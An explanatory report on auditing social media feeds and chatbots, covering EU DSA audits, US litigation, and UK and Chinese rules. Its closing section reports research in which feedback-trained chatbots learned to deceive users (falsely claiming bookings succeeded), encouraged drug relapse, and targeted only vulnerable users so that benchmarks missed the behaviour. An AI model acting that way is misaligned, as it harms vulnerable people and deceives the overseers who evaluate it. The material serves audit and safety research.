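A count of referrals is hard to interpret because a company that reports 10,000 could have referred nearly every user at risk or missed most of them. An auditor would also need to know how many users expressed suicidal thoughts, which the company could estimate by having people review a random sample of conversations.

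In September 2026, California added a law requiring AI companies to have safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. Requirements to change what a chatbot generates may face stronger First Amendment challenges than a short factual notice would. First Amendment law here is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat output from the chatbot service Character.AI as protected speech.

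### Documents from lawsuits

In the *discovery* stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. Most of this material stays confidential at first, but some becomes public when a party files it as evidence and the judge unseals it, or when lawyers present it at trial.

Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared documents released in US cases against Meta and TikTok with the companies' 2025 risk reports under the DSA. The reports described safety tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders. The court documents showed that often fewer than 2% of minors used such tools. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder.

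Adoption matters because a tool's average effect is its effect on the people who use it multiplied by the share who do. If a reminder cuts use by 30 minutes a day but only 2% of teenagers switch it on, average use among all teenagers falls by 36 seconds a day.

TikTok's leadership also initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%. A risk report that only lists the tools would not reveal this limit. Chapman and Steinberg also found that each company had internally classed millions of American minors as having harmful or problematic patterns of use.

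This evidence is biased because many of the documents come from plaintiffs' filings and expert reports. A damaging email may become public while a reassuring study stays sealed. The figures also concern American users. But they show that the companies measure these things, so an auditor in the EU can ask for the same measurements by name.

### The Meta settlement

In October 2023, a coalition of states sued Meta over features that they said drove compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram by young people. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy group. A trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement in its second week. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge approved the agreement on 26 August. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and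 three territories, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

Meta must limit teenagers' daily and night-time use, hide like counts by default and check users' ages, but the personalised feed stays on by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects in *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* that Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed. The low take-up of Meta's other optional tools supports this objection. The institute adds that a similar option in the EU has produced no measurable evidence of greater well-being, although outsiders there have had little data to look for it.

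The settlement contributes to transparency mainly through an independent auditor. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor can question staff and inspect relevant company data, systems and records, except legally privileged material. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general and publishes summaries. Swift (2026) notes that New Mexico, which won a separate court order against Meta the same month, did not obtain comparable enforcement terms.

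The auditor will set or approve the measures of success, and this choice may matter more than what the auditor can access. Suppose the daily limit is active on 99% of teenage accounts, but a fifth of teenagers keep scrolling on a second account registered as an adult's. An auditor who checked only the setting would report near-perfect compliance.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the auditor's term as five years, while JURIST reports that most of Meta's obligations last ten. If both are right, Meta could spend half that period without an independent check. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the limits on use last only five years unless Snap, TikTok and Google accept stricter ones.

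The settlement also ended a trial that might have made more documents and testimony public. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue and may still do so. Meta says it will set up an independent research foundation and share data from consenting users with it. That could help researchers, but a foundation that depends on Meta for data would be in a weaker position than researchers with a legal right to the data.

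### Proposals in Congress

A general right for researchers to access platform data would require a federal law. Senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Under earlier versions of the bill, platforms would have had to supply data to research projects approved by the National Science Foundation, much as in the EU's procedure for vetted researchers. The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require large platforms to publish yearly reports based on an independent audit. This requirement could face the same First Amendment objections as California's.

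### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risk that they will encounter content harmful to children. The assessments must consider how the service's algorithms affect these risks. Only the largest services, in categories set by law, have to publish a summary of their assessments. They must also publish yearly transparency reports containing whatever information the regulator, Ofcom, specifies.

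Ofcom itself can learn far more, because it can require a company to run a test and hand over the results, or to let officials remotely watch an algorithm operate. It can also order a report from an outside expert, called a "skilled person", at the company's expense. However, Ofcom generally needs a company's consent or a specific legal reason to disclose what it learns about the business, so the parents of a British teenager may never see evidence that led it to act.

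The exception is that when a child dies, Ofcom can help the coroner, whose inquest is normally public, by demanding information about how the child used a service. Before Ofcom had this power, data presented at the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, aged 14, showed that she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in the six months before she died, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

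Researchers have no comparable right yet. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require services, by regulation, to give information to researchers studying online safety, but the details were still undecided in September 2026. Meanwhile, researchers have lost older tools. Boutopoulou notes that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

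A taskforce established by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, examined what to do about this. Its September 2026 report recommends developing three routes together, according to Gardener's *Final report* (2026):

- **Scraping public posts:** regulators would issue clearer guidance, and a later law could protect researchers who follow it.
- **Data donation:** platforms and researchers would standardise the process, and people might eventually be able to donate continuously instead of requesting old files.
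- **A data intermediary:** an independent body created by law would accredit researchers and manage secure access to data that platforms hold.

The intermediary would take longest to build but matters most for auditing feeds, because the other two routes cannot give auditors access to a company's own experiments. A permanent body could also check datasets for missing records and reuse its security arrangements, so that each university would not have to negotiate its own. But it would achieve little unless platforms had a legal duty to supply it with data.

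Boutopoulou reports that the UK government expects Meta to extend similar protections for teenagers to Britain. The American auditor will answer to American states, so British researchers may soon have a more pressing need for their own data to find out whether the protections work.

### China

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users a broader opt-out than the DSA does. Every covered service must offer either results that are not based on personal characteristics or an easy way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. Companies may not design algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, and the provisions further protect minors. Like the EU's rules, they do not define how many hours of use count as addictive.

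Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The public can look up the registration and read the description. The self-assessment goes to the authorities, who can also inspect the company and demand technical help and data.

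The public descriptions omit the information an auditor most needs. In 2025, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, explained that it ranks videos by a weighted score but did not disclose the weights, so readers cannot tell which reactions count most toward a video's ranking.

Officials inspecting a service may also check whether its feed favours approved content, because the 2022 provisions require companies to promote "mainstream values" as well as to protect users. Independent auditors would struggle to test the off switch with simulated accounts, because Chinese services must verify users' identities, usually through a registered phone number.

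In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and offers emotional interaction. The draft required companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. A human had to take over when a user mentioned suicide, and minors needed a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. The draft also required services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to send the authorities a security assessment. An auditor should check these details against the text now in force.

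The right to leave a conversation is the most useful of these provisions for auditing manipulation, because it gives auditors a legal standard for judging a companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law contain no such rule. The security assessments could show how real users respond to these pleas, but only officials would see the assessments.

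### The four systems compared

| | User notice | Opt-out | Independent audit | Researcher access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Main ranking criteria, and notice that a chatbot is an AI | A feed without profiling on very large platforms | Yearly for very large services, with published reports | Legal right to public and non-public data, but little non-public access in practice |
| **US** | AI notices for companion chatbots in some states | For minors in some states, personalised feeds off unless a parent consents | No general duty; Meta's settlement provides for an auditor and public summaries | No general right; some internal documents emerge through lawsuits |
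| **UK** | Summaries of the largest services' risk assessments | Filters for some harmful content on the largest services, but no general right to a feed without profiling | No yearly duty; Ofcom can order an expert report | Ministers have the power to create a right, but no system was in place by September 2026 |
| **China** | Basic principles and purpose of recommendation algorithms | Recommendations without personal targeting, or an off switch | No public independent audit; companies assess themselves and the state inspects | No general right |

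## Judging the yearly compliance audits of large platforms

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company behind a very large service pays for its own yearly audit and chooses the auditor. The audit covers everything from complaint handling to recommender systems, along with any DSA code of conduct the company has signed.

### Who audits, and on what terms

A firm cannot audit a platform company under the DSA if it has sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, if its fee depends on the result, or if it has done the company's DSA audits for more than ten years in a row. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which exclude a firm that helped to build the company's compliance controls but not the firm that audits its accounts. Several organisations can share the work, so an accountancy firm could bring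 in a laboratory that tests recommenders. The company must give the auditors access to data, staff, systems and test environments, and must not influence their methods.

Auditors have to reach their conclusions with *reasonable assurance*, which the regulation defines as a "high but not absolute" level. It sets no percentage. Financial auditors often use this formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

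Suppose an auditor estimates a 50% chance that a feed supposedly free of profiling still uses viewing history (inherent risk), and a 40% chance that the platform's own checks would miss this (control risk). To keep the risk of wrongly passing the feed at 5%, the auditor needs tests that miss the fault at most 25% of the time (detection risk), because 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25. If the platform has no working checks, the limit falls to 10%. The delegated regulation requires auditors to consider all three risks but doesn't prescribe this formula.

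For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the first two both count as passing. An auditor who lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so overall opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms. A company with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would receive a negative overall opinion about 95% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰).

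If the auditor reaches a negative conclusion, it can recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an *audit implementation report* setting out its response. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a penalty, but regulators can take it into account. The company must publish the audit report within three months, according to the summary on EUR-Lex.

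Newly designated services have more time. Their first audited period starts four months after designation, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish. The first reports on ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which Peers lists as additions from August 2026, may therefore not appear until spring 2028.

### Techniques from financial auditing

The first DSA audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts. Solarova and colleagues describe its five techniques for gathering evidence. An auditor could apply all of them to a feed that should work without profiling:

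| Technique | Example | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the code that should keep viewing history out of the ranking | Another component that still uses it |
| Observation | Watch an engineer switch a test account to this feed | What happens on ordinary accounts |
| Inquiry | Ask the ranking team which signals remain | Anything the team does not know or mention |
| Confirmation | Ask an outside data supplier to confirm that it sends nothing about users who chose this feed | Data that the platform collected itself |
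| Re-performance | Repeat the platform's own test of the switch and compare the results | A fault that the platform's test could not detect |

These techniques are better for checking a duty such as publishing a report on time than for checking a constantly changing feed, because a check in May is poor evidence of what users saw in November.

### How auditors tested the same articles

Solarova and colleagues compared the 2024 reports by the accountancy firm EY on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with the report by its competitor KPMG on TikTok.

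| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose between feed options | Compared the feed before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Lacked evidence that the options worked throughout the audited period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported validating how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no error rate | Accepted the age that users state; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
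| Use no sensitive data to target advertisements | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made the party controlling a campaign's data responsible for it | Tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords |

EY tested YouTube and Meta differently, so the choice of firm does not explain all the variation. None of the three advertising tests would catch a system that learned to show a diabetes clinic's advertisement mainly to people who watch videos about insulin, because the advertiser would not have selected a sensitive category or used a forbidden word.

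TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of the evidence, while YouTube and Meta passed despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues worked from the public versions of four reports, so EY may have had stronger evidence in confidential annexes. Even so, this pattern gives auditors an incentive not to admit the limits of their evidence. It also fits poorly with the delegated regulation, under which a negative conclusion means that the company broke the rule, not that the auditor lacked evidence.

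### Benchmarks written by the platform

Platforms must give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, and auditors base their criteria on these. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the first audits of Articles 27 and 38 across six companies and shows how much the benchmarks differed. Snap defined an "easily accessible" choice of feed as one available to all users, so a setting five menus deep could pass. Pinterest's definition required a pop-up on the home page and a choice that took one click. The public version of TikTok's audit redacts its definition of "easily accessible". TikTok defined its "main parameters" as "broad categories of signals", while Google and X supplied no definition of the term.

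The depth of testing also varied. Pinterest's and Snap's auditors read documentation and code, while X's auditor reduced its planned tests because it could not get the experts it needed. The institute considers YouTube's before-and-after comparison the most robust approach, but Solarova and colleagues object that the auditor did not report how much the options changed the feed. Such a comparison also needs a control account whose options stay the same.

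A positive audit conclusion doesn't settle whether a platform complies with the law either. EY found in 2024 that Facebook's recommender options were "directly and easily accessible". A year later, the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its feeds without profiling easy to reach. In May 2026, the Irish regulator opened an investigation into whether Facebook users can select and change their preferred recommender. However, Meta may have changed the interface after the audit.

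### Results up to 2026

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports that companies published in late 2025, of which 19 had negative overall opinions. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it is partly assessing its own profession's work. The table shows the conclusions on the duties most relevant to feeds, as a share of the services concerned.

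| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulative interfaces (25) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Explain main ranking criteria (27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Let users choose between feed options (27(3)) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Protect minors (28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks (34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
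| Reduce systemic risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommender transparency or choice, whereas 13% to 25% of their conclusions on these duties had been negative a year earlier. Their main remaining complaint was that many platforms gave too little detail about how they weight ranking signals. Weak internal controls had caused many of the earlier failures, so the improvement is better evidence that platforms tightened their procedures than that they improved their feeds.

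Across all duties, negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. But KPMG's percentages for positive, positive with comments and negative conclusions add up to 100%, so they exclude every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor failed a platform on 11 of 100 duties and the next year declined to judge five of those 11, the failure rate would fall from 11% to about 6% even if the platform had fixed nothing.

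Companies began publishing the third round of reports in November 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The clearest improvement is in the criteria, as most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines also cover recommender systems, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, so auditors have a benchmark for minors' feeds that the platform did not write.

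The platforms also discuss generative AI more in their risk assessments. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide or forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with content made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating X's own chatbot, Grok. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on TikTok, so the figure doesn't show how much the company missed.

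More detail does not necessarily make a risk assessment useful. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analysed the rounds from 2023 to 2025 and concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency in their current form.

### Do platforms capture their auditors?

An auditor is *captured* when it depends on a company too much to criticise it. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes the most suggestive case, that of X, in detail. Among the auditors of the 19 services in 2024, only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on managing systemic risk. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender and advertising. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment.

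X refused to implement the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG found that BDO's report contained no negative conclusion on any individual duty. BDO nevertheless gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, a ground the delegated regulation does not provide for.

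BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In 2024, auditors taking this approach gave no conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. A second opinion would have been especially valuable for these services, as the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products and issued preliminary findings against the other three.

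The TikTok case also shows why auditors need to check more than procedures. According to Martin, the Commission said TikTok had identified some of the "rabbit hole" risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. An auditor who checked only that each risk had an entry and a matching safeguard could have missed the poor analysis.

Auditors do fail the companies that pay them. In 2025, 43% of reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and has rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running. Auditors seem more willing to fail a client on a clear rule than on a vague one, and vague rules would lead to lenient audits even if platforms didn't pay their auditors. Capture is a real danger, but the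 evidence so far does not show that it explains most positive conclusions.

Compulsory rotation of auditors would stop an audit firm from relying on one client for a decade, but it helps only if the platform cannot choose the replacement. It would not have prevented X from choosing a more cautious auditor after one year. Liability could deter auditors from passing platforms carelessly, but fear of liability already encourages them to say nothing. A better rule would protect auditors who reach a reasoned conclusion in good faith and penalise those who pass a platform on a duty without evidence.

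Publication allowed researchers to discover these inconsistencies. Such problems are harder to find when the crucial definition is blacked out or the documents stay secret. The Commission refused to release a risk assessment report, arguing partly that secrecy protected the purpose of the independent audit. The European Ombudsman took the preliminary view that presuming such reports to be confidential was unreasonable and amounted to maladministration.

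**Public funding** would address the conflict of interest most directly. The Commission could appoint the auditors and pay them from a levy on platforms, which already pay it a yearly supervisory fee. Auditors might then hesitate to contradict the Commission, so it would be better if an independent body appointed them. Changing who appoints and pays auditors would require an amendment to the DSA, whereas the Commission can initiate changes to the audit methods by revising its delegated regulation. There is an opportunity to propose both in the Commission's six-week call for evidence on the DSA, which opened on 4 December (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*).

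### Adding behavioural tests

The current rules allow behavioural tests. The preamble to the delegated regulation says that audits of algorithms should include tests, such as scraping and adversarial testing. The binding text is weaker, since auditors must always test the company's internal controls but must test the feed itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary.

Reports from the EU's board of national regulators can raise such doubts. Its second report on recurrent systemic risks, published in July, discusses protecting minors (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). An auditor who still relies on documents alone to assess minors' feeds should have to explain why.

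Solarova and colleagues propose a way to test whether platforms comply with the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Two groups of simulated users, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and locations, would use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the minors did not receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling the minors.

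That decision rule could fail a platform that obeys the law, because even a large difference may not be statistically significant in a small test. It could also pass a platform that profiles minors half as much as adults, if the test is large enough, although the law forbids profiling minors at all. It would be better to compare minors who have different interests, as the earlier audit of TikTok advertising in Germany did. The delegated regulation also requires auditors to set a *materiality threshold* before they begin, which here would be the size of difference that counts as a breach.

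The auditor could carry out the test in four steps:

1. Agree in the audit contract that the platform will not close or penalise test accounts, without revealing which accounts they are.
2. Run the test several times during the year, because the audit covers the whole period.
3. Compare the results with the platform's delivery logs, which can show whether an advertisement reached an account because of profiling.
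4. Publish the accounts' characteristics, the error rates and the code once the test is over.

Test accounts supplied by the platform would be cheaper, but they might behave differently from ordinary accounts. The delegated regulation covers this risk by including errors in a test environment provided by the company in its definition of a misstatement.

The cost would depend mainly on staff time. With two age groups, three interests, two genders and four identical copies of each account, the test would need 48 accounts and up to 960 hours of automated browsing. In the German TikTok audit, six accounts received 7,095 videos in about 60 hours. At that rate, 960 hours would produce roughly 113,000 videos. A language model could label them, with people checking a sample.

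Staff would also have to build and maintain separate software for each platform. Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to repeat two TikTok audits. At an assumed €10,000 per person-month, similar work would cost €90,000, excluding computing, phones and legal advice. Later rounds should be cheaper unless the platform changes enough to break the software. Most companies whose services have 45 million users in the EU could afford even several times that amount. The auditor would still need documents and interviews to check duties such as complaint handling, which simulated accounts cannot fully test.

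### A checklist for reading an audit report

- **Conclusions:** Read the conclusion on each duty and ignore the overall opinion. Count the duties without a conclusion and include them when comparing years.
- **Benchmark:** Find out who defined terms such as "easily accessible", and think of a bad design that would still meet the definition.
- **Evidence:** Look at the verbs. "Inquired" and "inspected" usually mean that the auditor asked people or read documents. Check whether anyone recorded what the live feed showed.
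- **Dates:** Compare the days on which the auditor tested the system with the full period the report covers.
- **Sample:** Look for the number of accounts, their ages, countries and languages, and the auditor's reasons for the sample size. The report has to justify its sampling.
- **Threshold:** Check how large a fault had to be before the auditor would fail the platform.
- **Independence:** Read the contract, which should be in an annex, and check whether the company has changed auditors after a critical report.
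- **Follow-up:** Compare last year's recommendations with this year's findings. Do not assume that anyone has verified the company's account of its improvements. The auditor's statement in X's 2025 report, for example, gives no assurance on the implementation report.
- **Outside evidence:** Search for court rulings, Commission findings and independent tests on the same duty. If they contradict a positive conclusion, see whether the auditor addressed them.

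## Checking whether a system serves human values

A video app can meet legal duties to explain its ranking criteria, offer a feed without profiling and keep targeted advertising away from minors, and still lead people to spend hours on videos they wish they hadn't watched. None of those duties requires the feed to be good for its users. A behavioural test can show, for example, that a feed contains 20% more hostile posts than a chronological one, but the auditor still has to decide how much hostility is too much and whose opinions to use in setting that limit.

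### Clicks and endorsement

Platforms usually rely on engagement to decide what to show because, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, a broad goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't specify which post a program should show next. Clicks carry some information about what people like, but people also click on things that annoy them and on headlines that turn out to have no substance.

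Researchers call what people do their *revealed preference* and what they say they want their *stated preference*. Suppose users click on post A 60% of the time, but only 20% say afterwards that they want more posts like it. For post B, the figures are 40% and 70%. A platform could combine the two signals by giving endorsement a weight *w* and clicks the rest:

score = (1 − w) × click rate + w × endorsement rate

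| Weight on endorsement | Post A | Post B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |

The order flips when *w* passes 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.29. The platform cannot determine which weight to choose from the clicks or the survey, and an auditor who cannot see the weights does not know which one it chose. The threshold also depends on the survey's accuracy. If the true endorsement rate for post B were 50%, the order would flip at 0.40 instead. Platforms ask about only a tiny fraction of posts, so errors of this size are plausible.

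### What Twitter users said they wanted

The experiment in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* measured the gap between the two kinds of preference. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts they followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. "Yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1. The averages come from Milli and colleagues' preprint:

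| | Chronological feed | Engagement-based feed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wanted, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Tweets hostile to political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Anger expressed by authors (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the two concerning what users wanted were small. On those, the algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed overall and slightly worse for political tweets. Even the algorithm's political tweets received far more "yes" than "no" answers, so the study does not show that people disliked their feeds.

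Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-based one.

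In an exploratory analysis, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by putting the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. Hostility fell sharply, and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The researchers had very few tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A real platform has a much larger pool, which may contain civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

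Most users never give ratings, so a platform would also have to predict them. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already do this, and that using the predictions can make users more likely to return. An auditor can therefore ask a company for its survey data and for the weight it gives to predicted survey answers.

### Feeds and people's broader values

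Someone can want to see a post and still think that posts like it make life worse. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, and compared the posts that X's algorithm promoted with everything published by the accounts each person followed.

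The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Posts about tradition, social order and following rules gained exposure, while posts expressing care for others lost it.

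Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are partly responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that did not. X has given replies much more weight than likes, so arguing with a post could bring the user more posts of the same kind. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The team had 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share applies to the labelled events, only about 65 were replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the mechanism.

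The value a post expresses is also different from the value a reader gets from it. A nurse who cares most about helping others may want to read about a rise in local crime, even though a model would label that post "security". A negative correlation is a good reason to ask users about their feeds, but it does not prove that the feeds serve them badly.

### When the system changes what people want

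Asking people what they want assumes that the system has not already changed their answer. A recommender can raise engagement by finding videos that suit a person, or by gradually turning the person into someone who is easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to detect the second possibility before a company releases a new recommender:

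1. Train a model on past users' choices to predict how their preferences develop.
2. Use it to simulate the same users under the new recommender.
3. Simulate them again under a "safe" comparison, such as a recommender that picks items at random.
4. Measure how far the new recommender moves people away from the safe path.

The distance is how much a person values the chosen items given the preferences the recommender produced, minus how much they would have valued them otherwise. Suppose a woman rates political rants at 8 out of 10 after using the recommender, but would have rated them at 3 after months of random videos. The distance is 5. A man who learned to love opera through his recommendations might also score 5, so a large distance is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish harm.

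In a simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the measure than one trained for immediate engagement, which in turn scored 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. The simulated users followed a theoretical model of how preferences change, so these figures don't show how large the effect is on a real platform. A real example of a lasting effect is that people began to follow activists when researchers switched on X's algorithm.

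Even if an auditor could measure every change, someone would have to decide which version of the person should judge the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before this happens, Bob would rate each conspiracy video at −100. Afterwards, he rates each one at +100. Suppose the system shows him three, the first of which converts him, and an ordinary video would score 0:

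| Whose preferences count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's before the first video | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob's at the time of each video | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob's after the last video | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

Recommenders that maximise engagement over time are closest to the middle row because they count each reaction as it happens. Bob's conversion therefore looks better the more videos he watches.

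Serving people's earlier preferences can keep them stuck, even though it seems safer. If a man starts therapy with a chatbot while endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, a chatbot that follows his original views would keep encouraging that thinking. Fulfilling an earlier wish can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

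Judging a system by its users' **later preferences** allows for the fact that people learn, but it rewards the system for any influence that leaves users content. A 15-year-old who has come to enjoy extreme-diet videos because of her feed may rate that feed very highly.

**Reflective preferences** are what a person would want if they had good information and time to think. They are the most attractive standard in principle, but nobody can observe them directly, so the auditor has to decide what counts as good reflection.

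Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The strictest objective requires that every version of the person find the system at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, a system can meet this standard only by doing nothing. Passing is strong evidence in a system's favour, but many useful systems, including good teachers, might fail.

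Carroll and colleagues show that a company cannot rule out manipulation by pointing out that its recommender predicts only the next click. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and damages trust later, so a system that ignores the future has no reason to avoid it. A system that plans further ahead would account for the lost trust, but it could also try to change a user's views if doing so served its objective.

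An auditor can ask people to judge the system before they use it, while they use it and after several weeks away from it. If the answers agree, the auditor can use any of them as the standard. If they conflict, the auditor should examine why people changed their minds. A view someone adopted after reading good evidence deserves more weight than one they accepted only because a feed kept repeating it.

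### Chatbots that learn to please

Chatbots create a similar problem when companies train them on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbots soon learned harmful ways to earn approval. One told users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. Another encouraged people to go back to drugs when they seemed to want encouragement.

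In one test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An auditor who tested 100 random users would have an 87% chance of including at least one vulnerable user (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but would expect only two, and two bad conversations in 100 can look like noise.

Williams and colleagues found that standard benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) missed the harmful behaviour. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored about the same as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned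 to talk people out of travelling.

The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to single out the people it harms. They cannot show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. Besides testing vulnerable groups separately, an auditor should therefore ask the company for a sample of the highly rated conversations it used in training. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company can check those conversations, and that other test questions may never trigger the behaviour.

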